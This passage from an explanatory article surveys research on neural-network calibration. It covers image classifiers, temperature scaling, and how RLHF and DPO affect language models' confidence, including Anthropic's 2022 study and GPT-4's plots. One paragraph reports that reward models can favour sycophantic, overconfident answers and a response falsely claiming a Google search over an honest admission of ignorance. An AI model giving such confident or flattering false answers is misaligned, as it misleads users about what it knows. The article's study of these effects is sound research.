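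Vishniakov and colleagues also tested CLIP models, which are trained to match images with their captions, and found them overconfident. Minderer and colleagues had earlier found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. The two teams used versions that different developers had trained on different data. This suggests that the discrepancy comes from training rather than architecture, although nobody varied the data alone.

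### Underconfidence in newer models

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) found that many recent leading models, including ViTs, tended to be underconfident rather than overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the same in three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which they compared with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer).

ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, while the ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 1.6%, below the ViT's 2.1% after the same correction. As with the 2017 ResNets, most of the miscalibration came from the overall scale of the logits, but ConvNeXt's logits were too small.

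Underconfidence can look like robustness when the data change. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%. If harder photographs cut its accuracy to 74% and its confidence to 72%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, although the model has become worse at its task. Hekler and colleagues saw this pattern on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original. The newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

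Correcting the underconfidence on clean photographs removes this protection. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 3.4 points on the most heavily damaged photographs.

Minderer and colleagues had already seen this effect in 2021, in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family of models. These models were strongly underconfident, their calibration seemed to improve under distribution shift, and they were the only family in the study whose developers had used label smoothing. The team then trained versions of another network with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how badly the photographs were damaged. After temperature scaling, the version without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Label smoothing had lowered the network's confidence without making that confidence a better guide to which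 answers were doubtful.

Softened training targets are therefore a plausible cause of the newer models' underconfidence, but Hekler and colleagues did not test causes. They list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation (altering training images to add variety) and regularization as candidates. They also tested only one model of each design, so their finding that accuracy and calibration no longer improve together on ImageNet rests on six models.

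The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT models on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. The two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, ECE rose along with error for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the newer models' apparent robustness on ImageNet came from their training, especially pretraining on large numbers of similar images. Calibration on ImageNet may therefore be a poor guide for hospitals choosing a model.

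### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tried to reconcile the findings of 2005, 2017 and 2021. They measured ECE on a model's training examples as well as on new ones, and wrote

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|.$$

The last term is the calibration generalization gap. The inequality is true of any two ECEs, so it explains nothing by itself. The explanation comes from two regularities in their experiments. Networks trained on log loss had a training ECE close to zero, and the calibration generalization gap was no larger than the gap between test error and training error. If both hold, then approximately

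$$\text{test ECE} \le |\text{test error} - \text{training error}|.$$

A model that does about as well on new examples as on its training examples should therefore be close to calibrated.

For example, a network that has memorized its training set gets every training example right with almost 100% confidence, so its training ECE is near zero. If it is just as confident on new examples but gets 20% of them wrong, its test ECE is about 20%, which equals its test error and is the most the bound allows.

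Carrell and colleagues saw a small ViT approach this limit when they trained it to tell cars from trucks, with 100 passes over the same 10,000 synthetic images. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, its test ECE stayed below 5%, even though its test error was above 20%. Test error then kept falling while test ECE rose, until the two were close. The training ECE went to zero. When they used new images throughout training, test ECE stayed at about 5% or less. The bound also held for ResNets, AlexNet, MLP-Mixers and other designs, and on a version of the task with ten labels.

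This explanation fits the 2017 results well. A deeper or wider ResNet can fit 45,000 photographs more tightly, which can make it more overconfident on new ones, while weight decay loosens the fit. The explanation is also consistent with the small networks of 2005 being calibrated.

The account fits the later models less well. It gives an upper bound on ECE but doesn't predict how far below that bound a model's ECE will be, and the ViTs and BiT models have ECEs far below their error rates. It also doesn't obviously explain underconfidence. Carrell and colleagues used ordinary log loss and no data augmentation, and a model trained on softened targets may well be underconfident even on its training examples. They say that they observed both regularities in natural settings and that neither is universal.

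A later experiment qualifies the first regularity. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. Training ECE rose in the middle of training before falling again, so it did not stay close to zero throughout. With an optimizer called Muon, it ended near zero even though the network was severely overconfident on test images, so good calibration on the training set does not guarantee good calibration on other data.

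### When minimizing a proper loss gives calibration

Błasiok and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect calibration when training and test performance agree. Their condition for perfect calibration is that no remapping of a model's outputs can lower its expected loss, which is too strict for any real network to meet exactly. Their main theorem considers only adjustments in which the amount added to a prediction changes no faster than the prediction itself.

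Let $G$ be the most that such an adjustment can lower the expected squared loss. Błasiok and colleagues measure miscalibration without bins, by the smooth calibration error

$$S = \max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr],$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is the outcome (0 or 1), and $\eta$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope no steeper than 1. The best $\eta$ is positive where the predictions are too low and negative where they are too high. The theorem is

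$$S^2 \le G \le 2S.$$

The first half has a short proof. Expanding the square shows that adding $S\,\eta(f(x))$ to every prediction, with the best $\eta$, changes the expected loss by $-2S^2 + S^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$. Since $\eta^2$ is at most 1, the loss falls by at least $S^2$. Clipping the adjusted predictions to the range from 0 to 1 never raises the loss. So if no gentle adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar theorem holds for log loss.

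$G$ refers to loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the 2017 classifiers were miscalibrated because they had memorized small datasets, whereas training on a massive dataset makes training and test loss nearly equal. The BiT results fit this explanation poorly, since far more pretraining data did not consistently change ECE. However, those models all finished their training on ImageNet, and the figures in the table were measured after temperature scaling had removed any general overconfidence. Błasiok and colleagues call the link between their theory and real networks heuristic, and their proofs cover only classification with two labels.

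Stopping training when validation loss is lowest does not ensure calibration. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the validation loss of an 18-layer ResNet into calibration error and refinement error, the part that adjusting the model's confidence cannot remove. The two errors were lowest at different times, so the point of lowest total loss was a compromise between them. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest, then correcting the confidence with a method such as temperature scaling.

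### Size and calibration across 523 models

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) is the broadest test of whether bigger networks are worse calibrated. It measured 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and found almost no correlation between ECE and either accuracy or the number of parameters (a model's adjustable weights). Within model families the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some families and negative in others. In the table, a positive number means that larger models had higher ECE.

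| Family | Models | Rank correlation between size and ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RegNetX | 12 | 0.96 |
| VGG | 8 | 0.90 |
| BiT | 8 | 0.85 |
| ViT, training methods with the best results | 31 | 0.67 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.03 |
| ViT, other training methods | 26 | −0.41 |
| ResNet-RS | 7 | −0.82 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.94 |

The two ViT rows are the most informative because the architecture is the same and the sign of the correlation changes with the training method. Galil and colleagues could not determine which part of the training was responsible. The ResNets, the design used in the 2017 depth experiment, show no relationship. Some families have only a few members. Rank correlation also ignores the size of differences, so a value of 0.9 may reflect very small changes in ECE.

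Greater depth therefore doesn't always make a neural network more overconfident. It did when Guo and colleagues added layers to a ResNet and trained it for many passes over a small dataset with ordinary log loss. In several later families, larger models do have a somewhat higher ECE on familiar data, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and some of the most accurate recent classifiers are underconfident.

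## Anthropic's 2022 test of a preference-trained model

Base language models see much of their training text only once, so they come fairly close to the conditions under which training on log loss should make a model calibrated. In July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a large study of calibration on exam-style questions. They found that large base models were well calibrated if the questions had the right format. They also ran a quick test of models that had been through RLHF, and these looked very miscalibrated.

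### Base models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and four other tests: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logic problems).

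Each prompt gave a question, listed the possible answers as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. They plotted the probabilities of all the options in ten bins of equal size, but calculated ECE from only the top answer, as most researchers do. This gives a larger ECE than counting every option would, probably because many wrong options get probabilities near zero and so add little error.

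The largest models were well calibrated on all of these tests, including LogiQA, which was difficult for them. Calibration almost always improved with model size. It also improved when the prompt began with five solved questions from the test itself. Larger models were also more accurate, but accuracy and ECE were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-bench tasks.

Guo and colleagues found the opposite effect of size when they enlarged a ResNet and trained it with many passes over 45,000 photographs. This difference fits the explanation that overconfidence comes from memorizing a small dataset, although the experiments differ in much more than the amount of data.

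### How the format changed the result

BIG-bench's default format doesn't label the options with letters, so the model has to write out its answer. Calibration was worse in this format, partly because different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. With lettered options, each answer is a single token.

Kadavath and colleagues also replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell a lot and calibration became much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Putting 20 solved questions in the prompt did not help. To use "none of the above" properly, a model has to estimate whether any of the other options is right, as well as how likely each one is relative to the others.

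In another version, the prompt contained one proposed answer, and each model had to label it true or false. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident.

Kadavath and colleagues then asked the model the same true-or-false question about answers it had written itself. The probability it assigned to "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt had no examples, but reasonably calibrated when it had 20.

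The researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On Lambada, a test of filling in a passage's last word, their Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would have scored. Adding Lambada and two other tasks to the training improved the score to 0.108.

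### The RLHF test and the temperature of 2.5

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models using the RLHF method from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an earlier Anthropic paper. The resulting models appeared very miscalibrated. This did not surprise the researchers, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

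The result is more convincing because one temperature worked for all three evaluations, which suggests that training had scaled up the logits by a similar amount in each. If each evaluation had needed its own temperature, correcting the calibration would have required knowing in advance what kind of question the model would face.

The evidence is also thin in other ways. Kadavath and colleagues presented the result in charts, gave no ECE for these models in the text and did not explain how they chose the temperature of 2.5. Under the earlier paper's recipe, reinforcement learning also starts from a model that Anthropic has already trained to imitate a helpful assistant, so the test can't show how much of the miscalibration came from preference training alone.

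### Why preference training can sharpen a distribution

The mathematics of RLHF suggests why one temperature could work. Let $p(y)$ be the base model's probability for a response $y$, $q(y)$ the trained model's probability and $r(y)$ the reward. Training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ maximizes

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Now define a new distribution

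$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is another KL divergence, so the expression is highest when $q = q^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this optimum as an updated belief, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

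Suppose the reward rises with the logarithm of the base probability, so that $r(y) = c \ln p(y)$ plus a constant, with $c$ positive. Then

$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}.$$

The optimum is the base distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove this in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* for the case $c = 1$, where the reward is the model's own log-probability. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) also notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the base model's most likely response.

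Rewards from human preferences could follow this pattern for two reasons. One is that people may tend to prefer answers to which the base model assigns a high probability of being right. In Anthropic's recipe, the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and people prefer the first answer in two out of three comparisons. The odds are then 2 to 1, so the rewards differ by $\ln 2$, which equals $\ln 0.60 - \ln 0.30$. If every pair worked this way, $c$ would be 1, and a penalty of $\beta = 2/3$ would give a power of 2.5.

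The other reason is that people like familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to rate the response with the higher base-model probability as more helpful. The estimate of $c$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use average log-probability per token and a particular rating scale, so they cannot be used to predict the power for Anthropic's models.

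The table shows an idealized case with three possible answers and a power of 2.5.

| Answer | Base model | After sharpening | After temperature scaling with $T$ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the base model is calibrated, its top answer on questions like this is right 60% of the time. Sharpening doesn't change which answer is most likely, so accuracy stays at 60% while confidence rises to 84%. Raising probabilities to the power 2.5 is the same as multiplying the logits by 2.5, so dividing the sharpened logits by 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. Training an image classifier too long on a small dataset can scale up its logits in much the same way.

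### How well the derivation fits Anthropic's models

Anthropic's training did not reach this optimum. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, the penalty strength was 0.001, so small that the penalty might have been unnecessary. With $c = 1$, the optimum would be the base distribution raised to the power 1,001. Almost every answer would then have a confidence close to 100%, and a temperature of 2.5 would hardly change that.

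The limited length of training probably had the same effect as a stronger penalty. In a simple model of learning, each response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. After a time $t$, its probability is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$, which is the same formula with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. Stopping early therefore produces only mild sharpening, even without a penalty. Real training does not follow this model exactly.

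The earlier paper contains other signs of sharpening. In a test of gender bias, the researchers compared the probabilities of 76 occupations after male and female words. The RLHF models had higher bias scores than models trained only to imitate an assistant, but lowering the imitating models' temperature to about 0.6 gave them similar scores. The researchers attributed the higher scores to the RLHF models' more concentrated distributions. A temperature of 0.6 corresponds to a power of about 1.7, compared with the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues needed. Both estimates indicate sharpening, but they differ in size and come from different models and tasks.

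On answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the RLHF models showed a larger gap in log-probability between popular and unpopular answers than a model without RLHF did, but their log loss was worse. Sharpening would produce both effects, although the larger gap could also mean that the RLHF models were better at judging answers.

The derivation also doesn't explain why the sharpening should carry over to the answer letters of an exam question. Anthropic applied reinforcement learning to about 500,000 conversation prompts, not to multiple-choice exams, and the formula describes responses to those training prompts. Experiments showed that the sharpening did carry over, fairly evenly across three evaluations.

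### When one temperature is not enough

Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair. This can happen when the reward depends on something other than the base probability, such as tone. Suppose the second answer in the table sounds more assured than the others, and people like this enough to make $e^{r/\beta}$ four times as large for it. The probabilities become 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05. The model now chooses the second answer with 63% confidence, but that answer is right 30% of the time.

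No temperature can undo this change. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature can only flatten or sharpen a model's existing preferences. In this example, the temperature with the lowest expected log loss is about 2.4, which still leaves the second answer with 48% confidence. Even an infinite temperature would leave it with 33%. Over a whole test, a high enough temperature might still make average confidence equal accuracy, but only by making the model underconfident on questions where tone made no difference.

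Reward models sometimes give higher scores to worse responses. Anthropic's reward models scored a response that claimed to have searched Google and contained subtle errors much higher than one that admitted not knowing the answer. This was the worst case the researchers found, and they had written both responses themselves, so it was unlike the reward models' training data. Other researchers have found more systematic biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines how reward models rely on surface features such as length, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how biased human ratings can lead to a reward for agreeing with the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

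A single temperature also fails if training sharpens some answers more than others, because it overcorrects the answers that training changed least. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a learned method to predict a separate temperature for each token.

A post-trained model can be calibrated without an answer key by choosing the temperature that brings its probabilities closest to the base model's, but changes in the top answer cause trouble for this method. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, point out that when the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence is not about the post-trained model's answer. If there are only two options, the closest match on such a question is an infinite temperature, which gives each option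 50%. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but it doesn't always hold. In the example about tone, the closest match is a temperature of about 2.4. They solve the problem by using only questions on which the models agree, while *SupportCal* (2026) keeps the others but weights them by how much support the answer gets from base models.

Adjusting the temperature worked on single-letter answers but may not work on long ones, because software applies temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a base model starts its answer with one of two words, each with probability 0.5. The first word has only one possible continuation, while the second has ten equally likely ones. If the probabilities of the complete answers are squared and rescaled, the first word's probability rises to 91%. Applying a temperature of 2 to each token lowers it only to 76%, rather than restoring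 the original 50%. Tomihari and Sato prove that the size of this discrepancy depends on how spread out the possible continuations are.

### A brief part of a long paper

Kadavath and colleagues called the RLHF test a "quick experiment" and covered it in five sentences and a set of charts. They listed it among their contributions but didn't mention it in the abstract. Under limitations, they wrote that RLHF models "will not be so well-calibrated" and that some of the paper's methods may work less well on them.

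Later papers have cited the study as evidence that calibration is lost, although it was mainly about base models. For example, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites it, along with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, as evidence that post-training significantly degrades calibration. That passage does not mention that adjusting a single temperature largely restored calibration in Anthropic's study.

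## The calibration plots in the GPT-4 report

In March 2023, eight months after Anthropic's study, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* presented two calibration plots that several later papers cite or reprint. Both are reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU questions, one for the base model and one for the model after post-training. OpenAI took the confidence from the log-probabilities of the answer letters A, B, C and D.

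The ECE printed on the base model's plot is 0.007, and the one on the post-trained model's plot is 0.074. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal. The post-trained model is clearly overconfident where it gives an option a probability of about 60% to 90%, but it stays closer to the diagonal between 10% and 40%.

The plots include all four options and not only the top answer, which makes it hard to tell from the ECE how overconfident the model was. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 95% in its top answers but gets only 80% of them right. Because the four probabilities sum to 100%, those of the other three options are 5 points too low on average. The ECE is 0.15 if it counts only the top answer, but (0.15 + 3 × 0.05)/4 = 0.075 if it counts all four. OpenAI did not explain its calculation, so GPT-4's confidence in its top answers may have been about 7 or about 15 points too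 high.

The higher figure would mean that the questions or the prompt were harder than usual. The base model got 86.4% right on the whole of MMLU, with five solved questions in the prompt. At that accuracy, its average confidence can't be more than 13.6 points too high.

### A short passage under Limitations

The GPT-4 report presents the finding in two sentences and a caption in its limitations section, just after a warning that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong. OpenAI called the base model "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training reduced its calibration. In the caption, OpenAI wrote more bluntly that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

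OpenAI did not identify the subset of questions, give its size or report the model's accuracy on it. It also did not say which training stage caused the loss of calibration. GPT-4's post-training included RLHF, with additional rewards from classifiers that checked, for example, whether the model had refused a harmful request. OpenAI withheld further details of the training method, citing competition and safety. It did not report trying temperature scaling, which had largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's models the year before.

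The report compares GPT-4's calibration only with its base model's. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares it with that of GPT-3.5, its predecessor, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. A model can therefore lose calibration in post-training and still be much better calibrated than an earlier model.

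### Equal exam scores before and after RLHF

Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI compared the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people, and the two did equally well on average. Exam scores alone would suggest that post-training had changed very little.

Equal scores are what one would expect if post-training had only sharpened the probabilities, since sharpening leaves the top answer the same. But they don't prove that this is all it did. A model could also change many of its answers and gain as many marks as it lost. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, GPT-4's accuracy rose substantially after RLHF, so post-training must have changed some of its top answers there. (OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions.)

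### Whether the model lost track of its own uncertainty

One explanation for the second plot is that post-training destroyed the information that separates GPT-4's more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. In that case, its confidence would no longer help predict which answers are right.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this on 14 chat models with about 21,000 multiple-choice questions. Most of the models were overconfident. For each one, the researchers also calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% means that confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart, and 100% means that it separates them perfectly. These are some of the results:

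| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, kept a good deal of information about its own uncertainty. More accurate models generally had a higher AUROC but were not noticeably better calibrated.

Plaut and colleagues also used this information to decide when a model should abstain, and they needed only 20 questions with known answers to set the confidence threshold. They gave one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus two for a wrong answer. Abstaining below the threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

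Plaut and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. But they did not test the base versions of these models, so we can't tell from their results how much information was lost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR were equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by 16 points. This may be because some training methods do more damage than others, or because the two base models differed from the start.

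*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gave further supervised training to a small Qwen3 model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, which brought its average ECE to 0.034 and its AUROC to 0.879. But this training used the same kinds of task as the test and included practice at judging answers, so the model may have learned to estimate its uncertainty from scratch. The result therefore shows that the damage can be repaired, but not that the information had survived.

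### Whether the probabilities now describe replies

Another explanation is that post-training changes what the probabilities mean. On exam questions, a base model's probability for "A" is roughly an estimate of how likely A is to be correct. Once the model has been trained to produce replies that earn a high reward, that probability is how often it will reply "A".

If answer A has an 80% chance of being correct, training that rewards correct replies pushes the model's probability of replying "A" towards 100%. A reliability diagram would then show overconfidence even if the network still contained an accurate estimate of 80%.

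On this view, the second GPT-4 plot shows how decisively the model answers, not its estimate of whether the answer is correct. That makes the loss of calibration less alarming, but software that treats the probabilities as confidence will still misjudge how likely answers are to be correct. The original estimate is useful only if it can be recovered, for example by temperature scaling or by prompting the model to state its confidence.

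If training had fully sharpened the probabilities, every top answer would have a probability close to 100%. GPT-4's second plot also shows answers at intermediate probabilities, so the sharpening was only partial. This would also explain why the plot is closer to the diagonal at 10% to 40% than at 60% to 90%. Suppose the four options have calibrated probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%, and training raises them to the power of 2.5, the amount of sharpening that Anthropic's correction implied. Rescaled to sum to 100%, they become about 60%, 29%, 5% and 5%. The top option is now 20 points too high, while the second is off by only 1 point.

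*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers some evidence that the training objective matters. It compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The first two, trained on log loss, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is expected if probabilities keep their original meaning only under a proper score. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning caused most of the miscalibration in its models and RLHF added little, which this explanation does not predict.

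Training can both remove information from the output probabilities and change their meaning. As it pushes the probability of every top answer towards 100%, the differences between easy and hard questions shrink, and at the limit they disappear. GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC suggests that the model was still far from that point.

### Whether post-training traded calibration for fewer false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a paper first released in 2023, proposed a third explanation: a loss of calibration may be the price of making fewer false statements. A hallucination, in their sense, is a plausible but false statement. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, and assume that the training text contains no errors. With high probability,

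$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}.$$

The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical result that the share of facts appearing exactly once in the training text is close to the share of facts in new text that the training text did not contain. A calibrated model assigns about that much total probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. If half the facts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will make up about half of its statements about lunches.

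A model could avoid hallucinating by repeating only facts it has seen, but it would then be miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala reprinted the two GPT-4 plots and wrote that post-training had reduced hallucination but worsened calibration, as their theory suggested. In the same caption, they noted that the plots show calibration on a multiple-choice test, which is not the kind of calibration they study.

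This difference is a serious problem for the explanation. In their theorem, a model is calibrated if its statements match the frequencies of facts in ordinary text, whereas in the GPT-4 plots it is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. A model that replies "I don't know" whenever it is unsure no longer matches ordinary text, because people rarely write that, but the probabilities it gives its other answers can still match how often they are right.

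A later paper drops the trade-off for multiple-choice questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to cover prompts and abstention. For questions with exactly one right answer among $C$ options and no option to abstain, they prove that

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right) \times \text{opt}.$$

Here opt is the lowest error rate that any model of a given type can achieve when it uses a probability cut-off to separate valid answers from invalid ones. The lower limit on the error rate has no miscalibration term, so becoming miscalibrated does not reduce it on a test like MMLU.

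Sharpening can still reduce mistakes if software samples answers according to the model's probabilities. With calibrated probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a sampled answer is right 46% of the time. If training sharpens them to 84%, 15% and 1%, it is right 55% of the time. But always choosing the top answer is right 60% of the time and requires no change to the model's probabilities.

OpenAI's results don't establish the trade-off either. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, but that compares two different models, not one model before and after post-training. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA did improve after post-training, but that benchmark tests common misconceptions, which appear many times in training text, whereas the theorem is about facts that appear once.

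Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem more directly. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. In transformer language models fine-tuned on short biographies, repeating as few as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy.

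Some kinds of miscalibration can therefore reduce false statements. However, Miao and Kearns produced it by repeating true facts, not by training on preferences. In their unaltered word-pair models, miscalibration and hallucination rose together. The trade-off may well exist for free-form statements about rare facts, but it poorly explains overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. A change in what the probabilities mean fits the GPT-4 plots better, although outsiders cannot test this on GPT-4 without access to its base model.

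Kalai and colleagues reprinted the plots again in 2025, but their caption no longer mentions a trade-off. They use the plots mainly as evidence that base models are calibrated, and note that post-training may use reinforcement learning instead of log loss.

### No comparable plots for later models

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable pair of plots for any later model. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors were at OpenAI or had worked on the research there, yet the paper reprinted the plots from 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.5 or GPT-OSS, a model with downloadable weights. OpenAI's public before-and-after evidence therefore still comes from one model and an unidentified subset of one test.

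## Open models measured before and after each training stage

OpenAI's two plots compare GPT-4 before and after all of post-training, so they can't show which stage caused the loss of calibration. Some developers of open models release the weights after every stage, so outsiders can measure each version. The results conflict. In 2023 researchers found that instruction tuning caused most of the loss and RLHF almost none, but in a more recent series of models ECE rose most during DPO.

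### Instruction tuning and RLHF on LLaMA-7B

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* followed LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, through instruction tuning and RLHF. The researchers compared instruction tuning on two datasets. Alpaca contained 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written tasks. The other dataset contained 11,000 English exchanges from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. They sampled both datasets to the same size and trained on each for three passes.

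After each pass, they measured ECE on three tasks: predicting a token in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. They report the results in bar charts, without exact figures. Calibration generally got worse with each pass, and training on Alpaca harmed it most. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated than the base model, perhaps because it had learned to follow instructions, but further passes reversed the gain. The decline over repeated passes resembles that of the image classifiers that became overconfident after many passes over a small dataset.

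The researchers suspected that Alpaca did more harm because its examples were too alike. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's fell into dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. But the two sets differ in authorship as well as variety, so the experiment can't show whether synthetic data itself does harm.

The training method also affected calibration. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. With LoRA, extra passes often raised ECE by only about 0.1 percentage points.

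For RLHF, the researchers started from the model they had tuned on Alpaca. They trained the reward model on GPT-4's rankings of responses rather than on human judgments. Three passes of reinforcement learning caused no significant rise in ECE. However, they used LoRA for this stage too, and LoRA had prevented most of the harm from instruction tuning. The result is weak evidence about RLHF that changes all of a model's weights, or about RLHF on larger models.

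### A larger jump after DPO

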